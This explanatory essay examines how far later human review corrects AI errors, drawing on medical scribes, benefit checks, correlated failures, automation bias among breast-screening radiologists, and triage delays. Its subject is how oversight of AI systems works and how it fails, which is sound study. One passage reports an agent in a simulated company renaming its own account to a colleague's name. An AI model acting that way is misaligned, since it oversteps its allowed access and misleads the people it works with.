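# Relying on later human review to correct AI errors: how far the evidence justifies it

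## What does a later human check have to do, and how is its worth calculated?

Many AI systems work in stages. In the upstream stage, a program produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a draft letter, a piece of code or a decision to remove a post. In downstream review, a person can change or reject that output, either before or after it takes effect. Designers and buyers often accept upstream errors because they expect downstream review to correct them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring what a system does and intervening when needed. It also warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

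AI medical scribes illustrate the reasoning behind relying on later human review. A scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a clinical note for the doctor to read, correct and file in the patient's record. In 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported on the twenty scribes that the province's purchasing agency had approved. All twenty made at least one error in tests on simulated visits, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals. The errors included invented information, wrong medications and missing details about mental health. Physicians objected that the auditor had not allowed for the doctor's review of each note. A minister quoted by the radio station CJME added that the errors had come up only in testing, and that doctors who use scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

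The objection is partly right. An error in a draft does no harm if the doctor removes it, so the software's error rate overstates the error rate of the finished record. The physicians did not say by how much, however, and the expectation of a later check may already have influenced the choice of software. When Ontario chose its scribes, the accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a product's score, while a presence in the province counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Giving accuracy so little weight is easier to accept if one believes that doctors will catch the mistakes. The auditor recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed each AI-generated note before it becomes final, according to a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute. Such a confirmation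 shows that a doctor opened the note, but not how many of its errors the doctor found.

Research software also relies on people to correct AI errors later. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline of AI agents that carries out systematic reviews of medical studies. If each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, only about 60% of results get through all ten stages without an error. The paper argues that this figure substantially overstates the problem, partly because people correct errors at set decision points. But it leaves testing whether those human checkpoints improve or degrade the pipeline's accuracy to a future validation study.

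### Four arrangements that go by the name of human review

An independent second reader judges the original case without first seeing the AI's answer. Breast screening has long used a version of this called double reading, in which two people assess the same X-ray films and settle disagreements by discussion or through a third reader. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, considered what happens when a single reader works with a computer that marks suspicious spots. Studying the films before consulting the marks protects the reader's judgement better, but looking at both together saves labour. Nothing in an ordinary clinic forces readers to study the films first, and they may slip into the quicker habit without knowing it.

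A reviewer who edits an AI draft, like the doctor with the scribe, starts from the machine's version and can, in principle, see every output. Omissions are hard to catch this way because a missing symptom leaves no wrong sentence to correct. The doctor has to remember the consultation well enough to notice that the symptom is missing.

Other reviewers see only the cases that a program has flagged. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated such a system for SNAP, the United States food assistance programme. A caseworker works out a household's benefit, a language model compares the file with the calculation and flags discrepancies, and an experienced reviewer checks the flags before the agency pays. The simulation assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged,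 so the system corrects 64% of detectable errors. The model cannot flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. The reviewer can dismiss an AI false positive, where the AI flags something that is not there, but nobody reviews an AI false negative, where the AI fails to flag something that is there.

An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect. For example, a platform removes a post, the author complains, and a moderator restores it. The moderator sees only the removals that people appeal. If, hypothetically, one in twenty wrongful removals led to an appeal, even a moderator who never made mistakes could correct at most 5% of wrongful removals. People also have little reason to appeal errors in their favour, and a patient with an undetected cancer does not know there is anything to appeal.

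### Four things in a row

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an error from a test of commercial AI scribes. A clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, then chose a wrist brace instead, but the scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. Human review corrects this error only if the note reaches someone who can judge it, and that person notices the splint, replaces it with the brace rather than deleting the treatment, and does so before another clinician acts on the note.

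Three rates measure these steps. Reach is the share of upstream errors that come before a reviewer. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices. The share fixed in time covers the last two steps and is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects properly before the output takes effect. An upstream error still present when the output takes effect is an escaped error. Strictly speaking, an appeal prevents no escaped errors, because the decision is already in force, and can only shorten the time for which they do harm.

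One of these rates is easily mistaken for the overall worth of a check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to choose which AI decisions a person should audit. It measures failure as the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected number of all errors. This measure captures reach but implicitly sets the catch rate at 100%, because in the model an error can survive only if nobody audits the decision. The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, and it may be harmless where the auditor can look up the right answer. Elsewhere, the measure leaves out the errors that auditors review but miss.

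A catch rate also averages over very different kinds of error. In a hiring pipeline described in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a reviewer with a list of the candidate's real claims corrected every invented identity, but only about 55% of dropped qualifiers and plausible new claims. This was one reviewer without software support, and the paper treats the result as a plausible lower bound. Testing such a reviewer only on invented identities would still give a catch rate of 100%. The rate can also change with working conditions. People can miss more targets because targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), or make less effort because they know others are checking too (diffusion of responsibility).

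A later check has to lead to a repair, because noticing an error does not remove it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of AI agent teams. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 31% a checker flagged a deviation. No response in any run removed the fault. The checkers were programs and the runs came from collections of failures, so the figures do not carry over to human reviewers, but the distinction between flagging an error and repairing it does. Correcting the cause of an error can also leave some of its effects in place. One agent in a simulated company, told to get information from a colleague, renamed its own account to that colleague's name, messaged someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account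 name.

Human reviewers can stall at the same point because they lack authority. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked for the general conditions under which oversight works, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the resulting four requirements as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, the information needed to judge the output, mostly affects the catch rate, while causal power affects the repair. A nurse who spots a wrong dose but cannot change the order has a catch rate of one and a share fixed of zero. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue similarly that institutions may keep review in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to do it.

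### Counting the errors that remain

The steps multiply, and one further term goes on the end:

escaped errors = upstream errors × (1 − reach × catch rate × share fixed in time) + false corrections

A false correction is a reviewer's change that turns a correct output into a wrong one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simpler related formula, in which the rate of escaped defects equals the draft's error rate times the chance that checking misses the defect. In this model, that chance falls as the worker spends longer checking. Lijo also assumes that every repaired draft is sound, so the model has no false corrections.

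In an example with illustrative figures, an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. Its designer expects human reviewers to look at every case and catch 90% of the errors. In practice, reviewers see 80% of all cases, notice 35% of the errors among them and fix 95% of those in time. They also introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct outputs they see.

| | Designer's expectation | Review as it happens |
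|---|---|---|
| Upstream errors | 300 | 300 |
| Errors put before a reviewer | 300 | 240 |
| Errors noticed | 270 | 84 |
| Errors fixed in time | 270 | about 80 |
| False corrections | 0 | about 39 |
| Errors left at the end | 30 | about 259 |

The designer expected 30 errors but gets about 259. Of these, 60 were never reviewed, 156 were reviewed but let through, about 4 were noticed but not fixed in time, and reviewers introduced the other 39 while checking 7,760 correct outputs. Extending review to all 10,000 cases at the same rates would lower the total only to about 249, because reviewers would also spoil more correct outputs. Doubling the catch rate to 70% instead would lower it to about 179.

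Even rare false corrections can cancel the benefit of review. In this example, review would do no net good if reviewers spoiled slightly more than 1% of correct outputs. The margin narrows as the AI improves. Suppose the upstream stage gets 100 cases wrong instead of 300, and the reviewers behave as before. They now correct about 27 errors and introduce about 40, so the pipeline ends with 113 errors instead of the AI's 100. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates the difficulty of knowing which answers to overrule with an imaginary program that is right in 90% of diagnoses and doctors who are right in 80%. The article reports that human involvement tends on the whole to lower the accuracy of AI-based decisions, though some studies have found that it helps. A designer therefore needs the false correction rate for the specific reviewers and task, and cannot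 assume that it is zero.

Counting escaped errors requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Lijo defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, and an independent auditor looks for defects in the finished work without knowing how the worker produced it. The audit covers work done with and without the AI. An organisation that counts only its reviewers' corrections will count the 80 in the table but miss the 220 upstream errors that remain and the 39 new ones.

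The worth of a review also depends on how long it takes. The reviewers in the example check 8,000 outputs and reduce the total number of errors by 41, which is about 195 reviews for each net error removed. At five minutes a review, that is about sixteen hours of work per error, which is worthwhile for a missed cancer but not for a misspelt street name. Lijo calculates a break-even point between time saved and errors added. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks than unaided work, it saves time overall only if each escaped defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

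The same arithmetic explains the appeal of showing reviewers only flagged cases. Chohlas-Wood assumes that four flags in five point to a real error and that a flag takes five minutes to check, so each corrected error takes about eight minutes of staff time. In the simulation, review guided by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines the score with AI flags. The language model's ability to find such errors is an assumption here, and part of the saving comes from checking for less, because reviewers no longer search flagged cases for errors that the model missed.

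### Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If one check isn't good enough, a designer may add another. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, both will miss the same error 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), provided they are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

The rule fails when errors differ in difficulty, as they usually do. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fifth of errors are hard and each checker misses 90% of them, while the rest are easy and each checker misses 15%. Each checker still misses 30% overall. But both miss 81% of the hard errors and about 2% of the easy ones, which makes 18% of all errors, twice the 9% that the designer expected. This can happen even if the checkers never talk to or copy each other. The first checker leaves mostly hard errors behind, so a second checker who catches 70% of errors in general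 catches only 40% of the ones that remain.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of possible programs that would fail on it. They showed that separately written programs fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. For two programs, the chance of a joint failure is

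P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the two-checker example, the square of the average is 9% and the variance is another 9%, which add up to the 18%. Knight and Leveson's experiment (1985), reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, supported the concern that errors may not be independent. They concluded that any estimate of a multi-version system's reliability must include dependent errors.

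A person and an AI may find different cases hard, so Strigini and colleagues replace the variance with a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the human reader. This covariance can be negative. A program that is mediocre overall but good at detecting the cancers that radiologists overlook may help them more than a program that is better overall but tends to miss the same cancers they do. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already shown the same for software, where developing programs by deliberately different methods reduces the chance that they fail together.

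Strigini and colleagues worked through an example with invented figures whose size they considered realistic. Nine cancers in ten are easy to see and one is difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. When it misses a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. When it marks the cancer, the reader's miss rates are 14% and 40%. Overall, the reader misses about 19% of cancers, but the figures imply a miss rate of 46% among the cancers that the computer missed. Anyone relying on the reader to make up for the computer's misses needs this second rate, which the overall rate conceals. In this example, improving the software helps more if it reduces misses on difficult cancers. Cutting the computer's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their original rate lowers the reader's overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while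 the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

The catch rate in the formula for escaped errors therefore has to be measured on errors the AI actually makes. Organisations often find it easier to use seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the errors of the upstream stage, here the AI, by its miss rate on errors seeded from elsewhere. A result of 1 indicates independence, and a higher result means the checker is weak where the upstream stage is weak. If the result is 2, a reviewer who misses 30% of seeded errors misses 60% of the real ones.

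Organisational separation is a poor guide to whether two checks will miss the same errors. Ghanem argues that two companies with no ties to each other will share blind spots if they license the same AI model or train on the same public data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports an extreme case from a catalogue of satellites, in which two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of status codes. The table was wrong, but because both checks relied on it, they could never disagree about a status code. Somebody found the errors on a second pass through the data by going back to the catalogue's own definitions.

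A human reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is, as Ghanem notes, no longer independent of it. Part of this is anchoring, the pull of a first answer on a later judgement, whatever its source. Another part is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to treat the absence of one as an all-clear, despite other evidence. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) calls apparent over-reliance of this sort a recognised source of bad outcomes in computerised decision support. The 18% in the example of the two checkers does not include these effects. It allows for errors that are hard for everyone, but assumes that each checker looks at the case with fresh eyes, which a doctor correcting a scribe's draft does not.

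## Do radiologists catch what the AI misses?

Breast screening is a good setting for studying this question because its radiologists were checking one another's work long before AI arrived, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that everyone missed. In double reading, two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests based on her mammograms (breast X-rays). A further step, called arbitration or consensus, settles disagreements. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to reduce needless recalls.

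A human second reader finds extra cancers but also causes more false alarms. Across the 99,013 screens in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader found 616 cancers. A second reader who could not see the first reader's decisions found 82 more, but also recalled another 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) lists three roles for AI in this arrangement. AI can mark suspicious areas on the image a reader sees, replace one of the two readers, or sort scans by estimated risk so that people read low-risk scans fewer times and high-risk scans more. Programmes can also combine these roles.

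How the AI is used determines what happens when it misses a cancer. When it is an aid, the reader gets an image with no mark on the cancer. When it replaces one of two readers, the other has to spot the cancer alone and then convince the arbitrators. When it sorts images by score, a cancer with a low score may get one human reading instead of two.

### Cancers without a mark

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham tested AI as a reading aid and published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial program, Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from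 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the program would often be wrong. It correctly flagged 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and only five or six with the AI's help. The 39% is a catch rate on errors that the AI actually made. The unaided reading also helps separate two causes of failure. Readers missed 29% of the cancers without AI, because these cancers were hard for people as well as for the AI. The other 32 percentage points of misses occurred only when readers could see the AI's output.

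In the 14 cases that the AI wrongly flagged, by contrast, readers made fewer false recalls with the AI's marks than without them. Median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers rightly did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read it unaided, but only two did when it carried three false marks.

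Eye tracking showed small changes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On the wrongly flagged cases, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences fit a less thorough search, but they look too small to explain alone why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before.

### Why a missing mark did more harm than a false one

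An experienced reader can dismiss a false mark by examining the spot, but can catch a missed lesion only by searching the whole image as carefully as if the program were not there. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the study's lead author as saying that readers searched less and paused less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. In an earlier eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI support similarly spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That is a sensible way to read if the program is usually right, and the 12 radiologists in that study were more accurate overall with AI, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

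This explains why false marks might do little harm, but not why specificity went up. The program may have reassured readers. They had wrongly recalled most of these cases when unaided, so the images were already misleading. If the program put no mark on the spot that worried a reader, or marked it with a low score, the reader may have decided not to recall the patient. (The marks in the example above had scores of 35 and 10.) Trust in the program would then have prevented false alarms in the same way that it led readers to miss cancers.

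The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that combination in another set of cases with many cancers. With AI, sensitivity was 7% lower, specificity was 28% higher, and reading took 38% less time. Against this, Hall reports that eye movements in the Nottingham study changed only where the AI was wrong. But everyone read unaided first and with AI second, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from any other change between the rounds, and six cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked are too few to show whether there was such a change.

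The size of the drop is also uncertain. With only 14 missed cancers, each one changes the catch rate by about seven percentage points. Forty of the 60 cases had cancer, while in ordinary screening fewer than one in a hundred do. Readers behave differently when cancer is that common. In the *Reader bias* study, they found more cancers and raised more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The low-prevalence effect may also lower the catch rate in a clinic. The program was wrong in nearly half of the cases, which gave readers good reason to distrust it, while a clinic's program is wrong far less often. The catch rate in a clinic could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

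Inexperienced readers can find false marks harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had placed a false mark on the same scans. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

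### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects radiologists at different career stages. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The grade was correct for the ten training cases, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

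| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, graded fewer than half of the cases correctly. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which agrees with the results on brain scans.

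The experiment asked radiologists to choose between neighbouring grades, which is a different task from spotting a cancer that nobody has pointed out. It also has no unaided score for the 12 cases, because every reading came with a suggestion, and some of those cases may have been harder than the rest. In a later experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations alone and then with AI, after researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. The altered advice biased the least experienced readers in 41.7% of cases. In the most experienced group, about one altered case in six still led to a biased decision, even with heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

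### A better programme with the same weakness

The largest randomised trial is evidence against AI making screening worse, though these experiments might suggest that it does. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of this trial, MASAI, in which 105,934 Swedish women had either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. As a result, radiologists did 44% less screen reading. If ordinary screening takes two readings per scan, this reduction means roughly one scan in eight was still read by two radiologists.

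Researchers also judge such a programme by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial. Sánchez (2026) presents it alongside the final analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
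| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers with AI to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

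The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Based on the rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 260 in the other. The AI group had about 80 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some may be dangerous cancers found one screening round early, which is what screening is for, and others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

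MASAI also doesn't report how often radiologists caught cancers that the AI missed. An interval cancer may be one the AI left unmarked, one it marked but a radiologist dismissed, or one too small to see at the time. The trial shows that radiologists using AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, which could be true even if radiologists seldom catch cancers the AI misses.

A simple sum shows how. The share of cancers that the whole arrangement finds is

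share found = f × a + (1 − f) × r

where f is the share of cancers that the AI flags, a is the share of those that readers go on to recall, and r is the readers' catch rate on cancers without a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that two unaided readers find 74% of cancers. The AI flags 85%, and readers recall 90% of the flagged cancers but only 30% of the others. Together they find 81%, which beats the unaided pair although r is poor. If seeing the AI's output had not dulled the readers, and r were 55%, they would find about 85%. An improved total can therefore hide cancers that the same people would have found without the AI.

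The low catch rate does more harm if the AI gets worse. If f drops to 70%, the same readers find 72% of cancers, slightly fewer than the unaided pair. With an r of 55%, they would still find almost 80%. Such a drop could happen in practice. Warren and colleagues point out that an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade has changed an AI's performance before. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook such a change. She advised each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases.

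### How often readers rescue a scan marked normal

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, come closest to measuring r in daily practice. They followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged scans "normal" if the AI rated them clearly unsuspicious. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they judged a scan harmless but the AI rated it highly suspicious, and showed them where to look again.

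In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 scans as "normal". Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Radiologists also accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts thus led to ten times as many diagnoses as the recalls after a "normal" tag, although the other radiologist might have found some of those 204 cancers anyway. The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 without AI.

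The AI also assessed the control group's scans, but the radiologists did not see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control scans that the AI would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on an unclassified one. Both differences would be expected if the tag discouraged a careful search. But the cancer counts are small, and the two groups may have differed because the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

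Radiologists may also catch few of the cancers an AI misses because there is little to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, an AI scored old Norwegian scans for which the outcome was known. The 70% of scans with the lowest scores were linked to 732 cancers. The original screening had found only 107 (15%) of these, and the other 625 were discovered between screening rounds. Many of those 625 were probably invisible or not yet there when the women had their mammograms. A low catch rate in daily practice is therefore partly due to radiologists and AI finding the same cancers hard to detect, and only partly due to radiologists no longer looking.

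Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when people did read them. More than half of the human readings in the AI group were of these scans, and they added very little to detection. A designer who counts those readings as protection against the AI's misses would greatly overestimate how much protection they provide.

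The safety net works partly because the radiologist reaches a verdict before the alert appears. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, used the same order in a simulation with 231 physicians in Turkey. After seeing the AI's mark, the physicians ordered a CT scan in 211 of 339 cases where they had at first ruled out a collapsed lung. However, the AI was right on every image, so the simulation could not test how well physicians correct an AI's errors.

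### When radiologists overrule a correct AI

If the AI replaces one of the two readers, the other can judge the scan without seeing its output, which keeps the AI from influencing the first human reading. The AI's influence begins at arbitration, where the main concern is often a false correction, in which people dismiss a real cancer that the AI flagged.

Warren and colleagues measured this with scans from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader with an AI from Google, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate. After arbitration, human plus AI did about as well as two humans, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Both sensitivities are low because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later. Using the AI cut screen readings by 46%, though more cases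 went to arbitration.

Before arbitration, either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15% for two human readers. Arbitration cut these figures to 9% and 6%, so most of the early warning was lost. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 52.

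The arbitrators had reasons to reject the AI's recalls of these 93 women. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of them, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas. Three quarters of the women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones and the AI could not. The arbitrators were also right far more often than wrong, since they rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls.

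The choice of which reader to replace also has a drawback. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one reader with AI raised detection by 18% to 20%, measured before arbitration. However, the human and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD suggests that radiologists hold an AI's flags to a stricter standard than a colleague's. Its consensus meetings recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but just 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Of the women recalled, 3.4% had cancer in the radiologist's group and 22% in the AI's. For invasive cancer, the figures were about 3% and 13%, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After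 Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. Multiplying the recall rates by the overall cancer rates gives about five cancers per 1,000 flags by a single radiologist and ten per 1,000 by the AI alone, so the AI's flags were more valuable on average even though radiologists acted on them less often. The investigators planned later follow-up to learn whether there were more cancers among the dismissed flags.

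Overriding the AI can look like good judgement. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers. They recalled 55 women, found 11 cancers and dismissed over half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms. The study concludes that readers were willing and able to override the AI. That seems right, but the study's count of 11 cancers doesn't show how many of the 1,290 women they did not recall had cancer.

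Consensus meetings also dismiss radiologists' warnings. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists had discussed 26% of the interval cancers in a Swiss programme at a consensus meeting during the previous screening. Arbitration is meant to reduce false alarms, and it does so by dismissing weak warnings, whether they come from a radiologist or an AI.

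### Does hiding the first reading keep the second independent?

When both readers are people, knowing the first reader's decision can influence the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who were blinded to the first reader's decision with those who were not, in 1.1 million English screens. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. If the first reader did not want a recall, the second reader asked for one in 2.3% of cases, whether blinded or not.

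Human readers thus followed a colleague's decision to recall a woman but not, as far as one can tell, a decision not to recall her. The reverse happened with the AI in Nottingham, where the harm came from missing marks. Copying a recall decision can still do harm, because two matching recalls can bypass arbitration. Where second readers were blinded, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% where they were not. Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.4% and 82.6% respectively. However, the centres chose their own practice, and first readers, who had nobody's decision to copy, also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded. Some of the difference must therefore come from the centres.

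A Dutch comparison cited by Cooper and colleagues did find that unblinded reading missed more cancers, with a sensitivity of 76% compared with 83% for blinded reading. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so an independent second opinion directly affected the outcome, whereas in England disagreements went to arbitration first. Independence is also hard to guarantee. British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, and European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

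Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested unblinded double reading with an AI. Four radiologists in France read scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after seeing the marks of a first reader, which was randomly assigned to be an AI or a radiologist. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. The net gain was seven cancers in 1,760 double readings.

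The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists had each found about 84% of cancers. After the second reading, sensitivity was 90.7% when a radiologist had gone first but only 85.2% when the AI had.

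## Do clinicians correct faulty triage recommendations and drafted messages?

Triage staff sort patients by urgency, and many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale from 1 (immediately life-threatening) to 5 (minor). *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* explains that the level directly affects how soon a patient is examined, tested and treated. If an AI suggests too low an urgency, its error delays the examination that would reveal it. By contrast, a radiologist who reads a scan after an AI will at least see the scan.

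### How a wrong ranking delays its own correction

Suppose a man having a heart attack arrives complaining of indigestion, and an AI suggests triage level 4. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, triage nurses have three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. The nurse accepts the suggestion and sends him to the waiting room. Twelve patients are ahead of him and the doctors see six an hour, which would mean a two-hour wait, but four more urgent patients arrive every hour and go in before him, so he waits six hours. The doctor who then examines him recognises the heart attack at once, so the catch rate in this example is 100%, but the share fixed in time is zero because the heart attack has already done much of its damage.

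The wait in this example follows from a simple formula:

waiting time = patients ahead ÷ (patients seen per hour − more urgent arrivals per hour)

As the arrival rate of more urgent patients approaches the rate at which the doctors can see patients, the wait grows without limit. With six such arrivals an hour, the man would not be seen until the rush eased. The same formula applies to a radiologist's worklist that an AI sorts by urgency. Sorting may still be worthwhile, because a program that usually ranks scans correctly brings most urgent ones forward, but scans it ranks too low wait longer than they would have without it. A nurse also has a reason to reconsider a waiting patient who complains or visibly gets worse, but a scan on a list gives the radiologist no such signal.

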